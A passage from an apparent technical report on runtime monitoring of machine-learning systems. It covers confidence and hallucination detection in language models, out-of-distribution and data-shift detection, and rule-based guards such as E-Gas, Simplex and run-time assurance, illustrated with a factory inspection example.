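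Althoubi found that reasoning has a similar effect. In all ten comparisons of the same weights with reasoning on and off, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which the model got fewer than half its answers right, from 37% to 14%. Agreement between samples still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.92 on those mathematics problems, compared with 0.95 without reasoning. The objection is therefore much stronger against treating agreement as proof than against using it to decide which answers to check first.

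A model can be confidently wrong even on questions it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which a change in the prompt led to such an error, with high token probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of errors on questions the model could answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with semantic entropy over the same samples, because each signal catches errors that the other misses, but it finds that consistently confident errors are still difficult to identify.

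### Probes on internal activations

A probe looks for signs of error in the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. In the simplest design, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, the developer takes the list of activations u at one layer and one token and computes:

$$\hat p(\text{wrong})=\sigma(w^{\top}u)$$

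The weights w come from training on answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A probe can run before the model writes anything or after it has processed its answer. If the probe runs first, the operator can stop a doubtful answer before the model writes it.

Tan and colleagues tested probes on the same repeated errors. The ranges below cover four open models and two sets of questions:

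| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

This partly answers the objection. A model can give the same wrong answer 15 times while its activations still differ detectably from those behind a right answer. But the probes did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, and worse again on questions unlike those in their training. Activations from a second model improved the results.

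Probes can also find errors within a long text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained them to flag invented entities, such as people or organisations that don't exist. It reported AUROCs above 0.85 for linear probes and above 0.89 for probes with a small set of extra trained weights in the model. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught about two thirds of the invented entities. At that rate, if 1 entity in 20 is invented, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

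The evidence for probes is mixed. On Llama 3.2 3B, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* found that semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either of its two probes on all three sets of questions. This may be because most of the model's wrong answers varied from one sample to the next. Running a probe is much faster than generating ten extra answers, but probes need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

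### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none, by comparing the writing of statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. In the simplest case:

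$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The misclassification rate is the share of statements that would be sorted wrongly if someone used the model's probabilities to separate an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements, and δ measures miscalibration at one threshold. For birthdays the middle term is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining usually makes δ small too. A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore write errors at a rate close to 20% or higher.

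Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that wasn't in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the second stage, post-training, often discourages that. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use this scoring. One of them is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale AI's leaderboard for it reports calibration error, computed from the confidence models state in their answers, but ranks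 models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then:

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula). An answer with a 70% chance of being right then loses 0.2 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice.

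The paper explains an incentive but doesn't show by experiment that new scoring would produce better-calibrated models. It reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Better scoring should reduce guesses, but it wouldn't do much about a misconception that a model has learned from many documents, because the model may be more confident in it than any target requires.

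### Setting a threshold

If scores are calibrated, costs determine the threshold. Suppose a missed defect costs the factory 50 times as much as a manual check. Then checking a part labelled "good" is worthwhile when the chance that the label is wrong exceeds 1 in 50, so the gate should send parts with a score below 0.98 to a person.

With the smeared lens, every label has a score of 0.99, so this rule sends no parts to a person. Given those scores, sending none is cheaper, since checking 36,000 parts costs twice as much as missing 360 defects. The photographs no longer contain the information they used to, and a threshold on the score can't reveal that loss. It also can't detect the shifted labels, because the shift leaves the scores unchanged.

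A threshold also has to be set separately for each model and kind of question. When Althoubi fitted a confidence formula on Gemma 3 and applied it to another open model, Olmo 3, the formula still ranked answers fairly well, but its ECE was 0.343, versus 0.097 for a formula fitted on Olmo 3. A threshold of 0.95 copied from one model to another could therefore send far too many or too few answers to a person.

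Confidence signals that rank answers well may also change few decisions. Althoubi used confidence signals to weight the votes among eight sampled answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Weighted voting was not significantly better than a simple majority vote in any combination, and the two chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

A threshold can still be worthwhile for an operator who has time to check some outputs. On Fable 5's answers from the relevant files, a threshold of 90 would have cut the share of errors among accepted answers from 11% to 5%. A higher threshold could cut it further, but it would require more checks and would help only while the remaining errors have lower scores than the remaining right answers. No threshold can remove errors with the highest scores without also rejecting the right answers that share those scores.

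## Unfamiliar inputs and shifts in the data

A threshold on the score can't reveal the smeared lens, but the smear changes the photographs, and a monitor can examine those directly. It can check whether a single photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and whether the whole stream of photographs has changed.

These checks catch different problems. A glove on the belt produces one very odd photograph and barely affects the hour's average. A slowly dimming lamp shifts the average without making any single photograph look unusual. Suppose the brightness of the photographs averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the dimming lowers the average by 2. The average of 1,000 photographs normally varies by only about 0.3, so a drop of 2 is obvious.

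### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a photograph and y the true condition of the part. The data can shift in three ways:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of photographs, P(x), changes, but the chance that a part with a given photograph is defective, P(y|x), stays the same. A new supplier's parts might have a different surface.
- **Label shift:** the share of defective parts, P(y), changes, but defective parts look the same as before, and so do good ones. A bad batch of metal might raise the share from 1% to 3%.
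- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes. A customer who used to accept shallow scratches might start to reject them.

Concept shift can change the right answers without changing the photographs. If the same scratched parts keep arriving in the same proportions, the model gives them the same labels with the same scores, so no monitor that sees only the model's inputs and outputs can detect the shift. The factory would probably first learn of it from a customer's letter. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) call concept shift "concept drift" and note that it usually makes a model perform worse.

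### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a photograph is from the training data relative to the data's normal variation. It works on features, the numbers that the model's second-to-last layer computes from a photograph:

1. Run the training photographs through the model and record their features.
2. Compute the average features μ for each label c, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how far they vary together.
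3. For a new photograph with features e(x), compute the squared distance to each label's average and keep the smallest:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

4. Raise an alarm if d(x) exceeds a threshold, for example one that 95% of familiar photographs stay below.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The average is (4, 10) for "good" and (10, 10) for "defective". A new photograph has the features (6, 12). Its squared distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17 from "good" and 20 from "defective", so d, the smaller of the two, is 17. If the features follow bell curves, 95% of photographs of good parts have a squared distance from the "good" average of less than about 6, so this one triggers an alarm. Both features differ from the "good" average by 2, but the second contributes 16 of the 17 because it normally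 varies much less.

The method depends on the model having learned features that distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training often doesn't require the model to learn such features. They trained a network to recognise planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

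Even when useful features exist, the detector has no way to identify them. Li and colleagues kept only the most relevant directions among the features of networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and this raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

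Methods based on the model's confidence also did poorly. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones across 14 models.

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies:

- **Larger models** learn more features, but even a very large one trained on internet-scale data left an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove.
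- **Training the model to be unsure about unrelated images** improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
- **Adding an "anything else" label** worked only for objects similar to the examples of "anything else" in training. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its examples could recognise bottles as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, because it had also learned the label "porcupine".
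- **Modelling the familiar data directly**, so that improbable inputs raise an alarm, can work worse when the model of the data is better.

The last result is surprising, but a simple case explains it. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar curve treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although unfamiliar inputs are rarely near −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that treats larger numbers as more suspicious reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

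Li and colleagues argue convincingly that these methods have no general guarantee, but they can still be useful on a particular line. A glove may well produce features unlike those of any metal part, and the factory can test this by putting a glove on the belt.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor for the gate has to catch wrong labels, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs might miss some. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside this scope. These differ from inputs outside the training distribution because models make errors on familiar inputs and often get unfamiliar ones right.

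One example uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network correctly labelled 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% when they were twice as bright, and 37.9% when they were four times as bright. It isn't clear at what brightness an image stops being familiar.

Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 at double brightness, and rejects exactly the bright ones. It identifies every unfamiliar image without a false alarm, but it catches only 196 of the component's 259 errors, a sensitivity of 76%. The 63 errors it misses are on the original images. It also rejects 804 correct answers, so only 20% of the answers it rejects are wrong.

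Guérin and colleagues ran this comparison in 54 scenarios, using three sets of familiar images, nine sets of unfamiliar ones for each, and two network designs. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using each image's known origin. This detector should catch errors most easily when the unfamiliar images show objects the network has no label for, because every answer to those is wrong. Even there, its median sensitivity to errors was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of them. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones or were deliberately altered to fool the network.

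The 7% would probably be much higher on a factory line, because it depends on the share of images that are unfamiliar. Suppose 1 photograph in 10,000 shows a glove or another stray object, and the model mislabels 1% of ordinary parts. A perfect detector of stray objects would then catch only about 1% of the wrong labels.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when they scored the monitors on unfamiliar images. They also improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network had mislabelled, which raised its average sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.77 with almost no loss of precision.

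Later work supports the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs "at best, a rough proxy" for detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally did less well at finding failures.

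*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal representation. The check would discard an answer if the representation lacked the meaningful features on which the model's answers normally depend, even if the image looked ordinary and the output was confident. For the inspection model, the check might reject a "good" label if the features representing the part's edges were missing.

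### When an algorithm can learn to detect the unfamiliar

The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so it isn't obvious that an algorithm can learn to recognise them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when it can. By their definition, an algorithm succeeds if, as it trains on more familiar data, its error approaches the lowest that any rule available to it could achieve. It must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

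Provably, no algorithm can detect unfamiliar inputs reliably for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. The usual obstacle is that some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look the same. Suppose a fifth of familiar parts and half of unfamiliar ones have the same dull grey surface, while other surfaces always reveal which kind a part is. If 10% of parts are unfamiliar, accepting grey parts gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting them gives 18%. If half are unfamiliar, accepting them gives 25% and rejecting them 10%. The best rule depends on how common unfamiliar parts are, which can't be learned from the training data.

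Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since a grey image with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256 to the power 1,000,000 forms, which is a huge but finite number. But the proof relies on a network that can represent almost any rule over all those forms, so it gives an engineer little assurance that detection will work in practice.

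They also give more useful conditions. If there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each familiar distribution and any margin, however small, a single rule comes within that margin of the best possible performance both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable set of rules, if unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones.

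Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that whether detection can be learned depends on a fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, even under a looser definition that lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. If the size of the gap is known, an algorithm can accept only the inputs that are closer than that to some training example. It then rejects every unfamiliar input and, with enough training data, accepts nearly all familiar ones. Without a gap, unfamiliar inputs may lie between the training examples, however many there are. The result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

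In the factory, there is a wide gap between the glove and the usual parts. The new supplier's parts may differ only slightly from the old ones, and in that case the theory doesn't guarantee that they can be detected. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach similar conclusions when AUROC is the measure of success, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

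### Testing whether the stream has changed

To find out if the stream has changed, an engineer can compare a sample of old inputs with a sample of recent ones. This is a two-sample test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of such tests, got the best overall results with this procedure:

1. Run both samples through the model and record its score for each label.
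2. For each label, find the share of old scores and the share of new scores that fall below every possible value z. Take the largest gap between the two shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

3. Convert each gap to a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and K is the number of labels. Dividing by K, the Bonferroni correction, allows for the fact that K tests have K chances to raise a false alarm.

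The inspection model needs only one test, because its two scores always add up to 1. Suppose 70% of 1,000 old photographs have a "defective" score below 0.02, but only 58% of 1,000 new ones do, and the gap is no wider at any other score. Z is then 0.12. With samples of this size, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 in 5% of comparisons, so the test detects a shift.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with α at 5%. The procedure detected them at these rates:

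| Shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Some or all images of one class missing | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Average over all simulated shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Shifts were also harder to detect when they affected few of the images. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 54% when 10% of the images had changed, compared with 84% when all had. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for individual inputs might work better when few images have changed.

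A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The test even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

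Large samples make this problem worse. If the factory compared one hour's 36,000 photographs with another's, a gap of 1.5 percentage points would trigger an alarm even with α at 0.1%. A new lamp or a different mix of parts could easily cause a gap of that size. Leest and colleagues report that two-sample tests raise too many alarms in practice, and that engineers often need information from outside the model to interpret the alarms. In their example, visits to a website by younger users suddenly drop. The test gives the same result whether the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older people, a competitor's sale or a change in the format of the data. The campaign is harmless, but the sale means the model needs retraining, and the format change means someone has to repair the code.

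In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate the detection of problems in running systems, but people still do much of the work of setting up the monitors and investigating their alarms.

### Counting the flagged parts

The share of parts that the inspection service labels defective is a simpler signal than any of these. Suppose the service was previously accurate and flagged 1% of parts because 1% were defective.

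If the lens is smeared and the model labels every part good, it stops flagging parts. On a healthy line, the chance of n parts in a row without a flag is 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 1 in 1,000 at 688 parts, or 69 seconds. About 7 defective parts get through in that time.

That calculation covers a single stretch of 688 parts, but a program that counts the parts since the last flag could raise a false alarm after every flag. On a healthy line, a run of 688 parts without a flag would occur about once every 2.8 hours. Waiting for 1,490 parts, or two and a half minutes, cuts false alarms to about one a year but lets about 15 defective parts through.

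The new supplier's parts reduce the share of flags from 1% to 0.8%, which takes far longer to detect. Suppose the factory wants a 90% chance of noticing the fall, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each test. If p₀ is the old share and p₁ the new one, the number of parts it needs is about:

$$n=\left(\frac{3.09\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The constants 3.09 and 1.28 are the bell-curve values for the 0.1% and the 90%. The result is about 44,000 parts, or 74 minutes of production. On a healthy line, the service would flag about 444 of them, and the alarm would sound if the count fell below about 380. With the new supplier's parts, the service would flag about 356 and miss about 89 defects in those 74 minutes.

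Even then, the alarm can't show whether the model is worse or the parts are better. If π is the share of parts that are defective, s the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of good parts that it flags, the total share of flags is:

$$q=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$$

More data would measure q more precisely, but it wouldn't separate π from s.

The shifted labels leave the count, the photographs and the scores unchanged, so a distance detector and a two-sample test would miss them too. Checking the count also relies on the service having been accurate before. If it had been missing half the defects from the first day, the baseline count would already reflect those misses.

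### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods also estimate the model's accuracy on new data before anyone has checked its answers, which is useful when the right answers arrive late or never. Each method has to assume that something about the relationship between inputs and right answers has stayed the same.

One approach assumes covariate shift and reweights old test results to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose 10% of the parts in testing were shiny, and a model mislabelled 0.5% of the dull parts and 4% of the shiny ones, for an overall error rate of 0.85%. If half the parts are now shiny, the estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4%, or 2.25%. This estimate is right only if the error rates for dull and shiny parts haven't changed. The method also can't estimate the error rate for parts with a surface that never appeared in the tests.

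With label shift, an engineer can instead assume that s and f are still what they were in testing, and solve the equation for the share of defective parts:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

For the new supplier, q is 0.8%. If the factory assumes that the model still catches every defect and flags no good parts, the formula gives a defect rate of 0.8% and no errors. The true defect rate is 1%, and the model misses a fifth of the defects. The factory can't detect this fault with the formula because the calculation assumes that s hasn't changed.

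A third approach estimates the model's accuracy by averaging its confidence scores, assuming they are still calibrated. With the smeared lens they are, so the estimate is correct, but the service still misses every defect.

Even a better formula for estimating accuracy needs an assumption about how the data has shifted. Suppose two factories have identical photographs, labels and scores, but one factory's customer accepts shallow scratches and the other's has just started to reject them. Any estimate that uses only the photographs and the model's outputs is the same for both factories, but the true accuracy differs, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without such an assumption, a shift can in theory reduce accuracy by any amount.

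One proposed way to judge whether a shift is harmful needs only a few labels. An engineer trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, picks the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and has a person label those. If the original model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In experiments, this gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy on the new data with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images.

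In the factory, an inspector could X-ray the 100 parts whose photographs look most typical of the new supplier. If the model had missed cracks in several of them, the inspector would know that better parts alone didn't explain the fall in flags. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so its error rate wouldn't apply to the whole line. The method doesn't work when the photographs haven't changed, as with the shifted labels or the customer's new standard, because the second classifier can't distinguish old photographs from new ones.

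## Checks against rules, physical limits and a simpler controller

The factory can catch some wrong labels without an inspector if it has a rule that every correct label must satisfy. Suppose it weighs each part just before the gate. A sound part weighs 200 grams, give or take 1 gram, so a part that weighs 190 grams has a piece missing, and the label "good" is wrong. A normal weight doesn't confirm that the label "good" is right, because most cracks don't change the weight.

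Suppose 1 defective part in 10 is underweight, which makes 36 an hour, and the model is no better or worse at spotting these than other defects. The number of underweight parts labelled "good" would then be:

| Fault | Contradictions per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Smeared lens | 36 | 100 seconds |
| New supplier | about 7 | 8 minutes |
| Shifted labels | about 36 | 100 seconds |

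The scale misses nine in ten of the wrong "good" labels, so it is a poor per-output monitor. But it works well as a rate monitor, because a healthy line produces no contradictions. It detects the new supplier's fault in minutes, whereas counting flags takes over an hour, and it shows that the model is missing defects rather than just receiving better parts. It also detects the shifted labels if it uses the label the gate applied to each part. The figure of 7 may be optimistic, since a part with a piece missing is probably easier to recognise than one with a hairline crack.

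### Range, rate and consistency

Most rule checks are simpler than this. A range check rejects a value that can't occur, such as a car speed of 900 km/h. A rate-of-change check rejects an impossible jump between readings. If a speed reading goes from 50 to 90 km/h in a tenth of a second, the car would need an acceleration of about 11 g, so the sensor is probably faulty even though each reading is plausible on its own.

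A consistency check compares two values that should agree. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) gives an example for automatic emergency braking, in which the forward collision warning must be on whenever the controller is in any of its three braking stages. A car that brakes for a shadow with its warning on satisfies this rule, and so does a car that drives into a wall without braking, because the rule applies only during braking.

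Where a check is placed determines which faults it can catch. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, 2022) divides monitors into those that check sensor and actuator data, those that check network messages, and functional monitors, which check the relation between a controller's input and output. In the 2020 paper's simulated braking system, only the data monitor detected an attack on the sensor and actuator data, and only the functional monitor detected an attack on the controller.

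Engineers also apply such rules to the output of perception software, which turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) cites work that uses plausibility checks to find "ghost" vehicles, which appear in the data but not on the road. A vehicle that appears in the middle of an empty lane without having driven there is a likely ghost. A missed vehicle is harder to catch this way because an empty lane is plausible.

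### Acceptance tests

In 1975, the computer scientist Brian Randell proposed the recovery block, which combines a check on the output with a second way of doing the work. The program saves its state, runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries an alternate routine. A recovery block for sorting might look like this:

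```text
ensure   the output is in order and has the same sum as the input
by       the fast new sorting routine
else by  the slow old sorting routine
else     report an error
```

This test takes little computation but misses some errors. If the input is 10, 30, 20 and a faulty routine returns 20, 20, 20, the output is in order, the sum is still 60, and the program accepts it.

Unlike a restart, a recovery block runs different code on the second attempt. The alternate routine may get the answer right, but programmers who misread the specification may make the same mistake in both routines. Restoring the saved state also only undoes changes inside the computer, so it can't bring back a cracked part that the gate has already let through.

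### E-Gas: a watchdog for the output check

German carmakers developed a standard way to combine output checks with a watchdog for electronic accelerators, in which a computer, not a cable, connects the pedal to the engine. They call it E-Gas. Carmakers have used its three-level design for drive-by-wire systems since the 1990s, according to Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*. An engineer's blog post, Adventure's *EGAS Architecture Concept*, describes the levels:

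| Level | Task | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Controls the engine and checks its own sensors and actuators | A broken sensor wire |
| 2. Function monitoring | Checks that level 1's inputs and outputs are plausible | Far more torque than the driver asked for |
| 3. Controller monitoring | Tests the processor with questions and answers from separate hardware | A processor that miscalculates or skips the level 2 check |

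Level 1 is complicated because it also manages ignition timing, emissions, idling and more. Level 2 is much simpler. In engine software of this type, it has its own table of the permissible torque for each combination of pedal position and engine speed. Suppose the driver is barely touching the pedal at 2,000 revolutions a minute, and the table allows 60 newton-metres. If a bug in level 1 makes the engine produce 150, level 2 can detect the excess and cut the torque. It doesn't have to calculate whether 40 or 45 would be best, and it wouldn't detect level 1 producing the wrong one.

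Levels 1 and 2 run on the same hardware, so a fault in it could corrupt both the torque and the check on it. The design therefore needs level 3, which monitors the hardware that runs the other two, according to the product documentation of dSPACE, a maker of test equipment for car electronics. The question-and-answer watchdog tests whether the processor that checks the torque still works, and can shut off the output independently if it doesn't.

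A watchdog is better used to monitor the program that does the checking than to detect wrong outputs by itself. In the factory, the program that compares weights with labels could send the heartbeat, but only after finishing a batch of comparisons. A missing heartbeat would then mean that the labels were no longer being checked.

In the Toyota trial, Barr described a throttle fault in which the software couldn't distinguish a corrupted command from a press on the accelerator. E-Gas also addresses this fault, because a level 2 check with its own reading of the pedal should detect the difference. The check needs a correct pedal reading, so Adventure recommends redundant sensors with separate signal paths, separate power supplies and different characteristic curves. If one sensor always gives twice the voltage of the other, for example, a short circuit between them makes the two voltages equal,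 which reveals the fault.

The guidelines in Adventure's post also limit what happens after a single odd reading. A fault counts as an "assumed defect" until it lasts long enough to become a "confirmed defect", and each status has its own reaction. The system may stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available. It must also test its shut-off paths in every driving cycle, from starting the engine to stopping it, because a broken cut-off switch would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

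The method needs a simple limit that is nearly always valid. Pedal position and engine speed are enough to set an upper limit on torque, but there is no similar limit for the number of pedestrians in a camera image. Cutting the torque is also safe only if someone can still steer. A self-driving car needs a fallback that can keep driving, at least until the car reaches a safe place to stop.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

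The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, provides a fallback for a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify, such as a neural network. It adds a simple controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that switches between the two. The complex controller can issue any command as long as the system stays inside a safe region, defined as the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

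Aircraft engineers call this run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, sets out how to use it to bound the behaviour of a complex function. Engineers need strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, but can accept much less for the complex function.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the same principle for safety-critical systems in general: if engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the architecture needs another component to compensate, such as a "guard" that performs strongly assured checks at run time. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can enforce limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow without detailed sensing of the core.

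The monitor has to act before the system leaves the safe region, so the switching time matters. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared. The braking distance is 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres.

A monitor that switched at 33 metres would be too late. It may take 0.1 seconds until the next check, 0.1 seconds to compute and switch, and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure. The network might also be accelerating throughout that half second. If v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration the network can command, τ the total delay and b the braking deceleration, the distance needed is:

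$$d=v\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the delay, it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 36.75 metres to stop, for a total of 47 metres. If the monitor had waited until the obstacle was 33 metres away, the car would have hit it at about 46 km/h.

The result holds only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a car that starts to switch 47 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 53 km/h. The designers could always assume a wet road, but the monitor would then intervene 84 metres from every stopped car, including many that the network was about to avoid comfortably. Measuring how slippery the road is would be better, but it adds another sensor that can be wrong.

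Some F-16 fighters have carried a monitor of this general type since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the pilot recovered.

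That success came in service rather than in a controlled trial, and the untrusted controller was a human pilot. It is good evidence that a late, automatic switch to a simple manoeuvre can work at very high speed. It gives less support for using the same method in cars, because mountains don't move and the aircraft has a map of them, so the system doesn't have to recognise the ground in a camera image.

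Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, designed a version for cars that has no such map. A safety channel runs beside the main driving system, with simpler algorithms, its own smaller set of sensors and a separate network. An even simpler emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle. The design uses heartbeats and watchdogs to catch crashes and deadlocks. It compares the main system's output with the safety channel's to catch a missed object, a wrong model of the surroundings or a planned path that leads to a collision.

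Such a comparison shows that the channels disagree but not which is right. If only the safety channel reports an object ahead, the cautious choice is to slow down, which is wrong if the object isn't there. Stopping can also be dangerous, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that found it could take several minutes to reach a minimal-risk stop. They used a formal model to prove that their switching logic meets five safety requirements. The proof doesn't cover how often the safety channel would detect a pedestrian that the main system missed, which only tests with real sensors could establish.

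### When the rule or its input is wrong

A guard can work as designed and still enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures in modern aircraft to the safety requirements themselves, and write that no accident of such an aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

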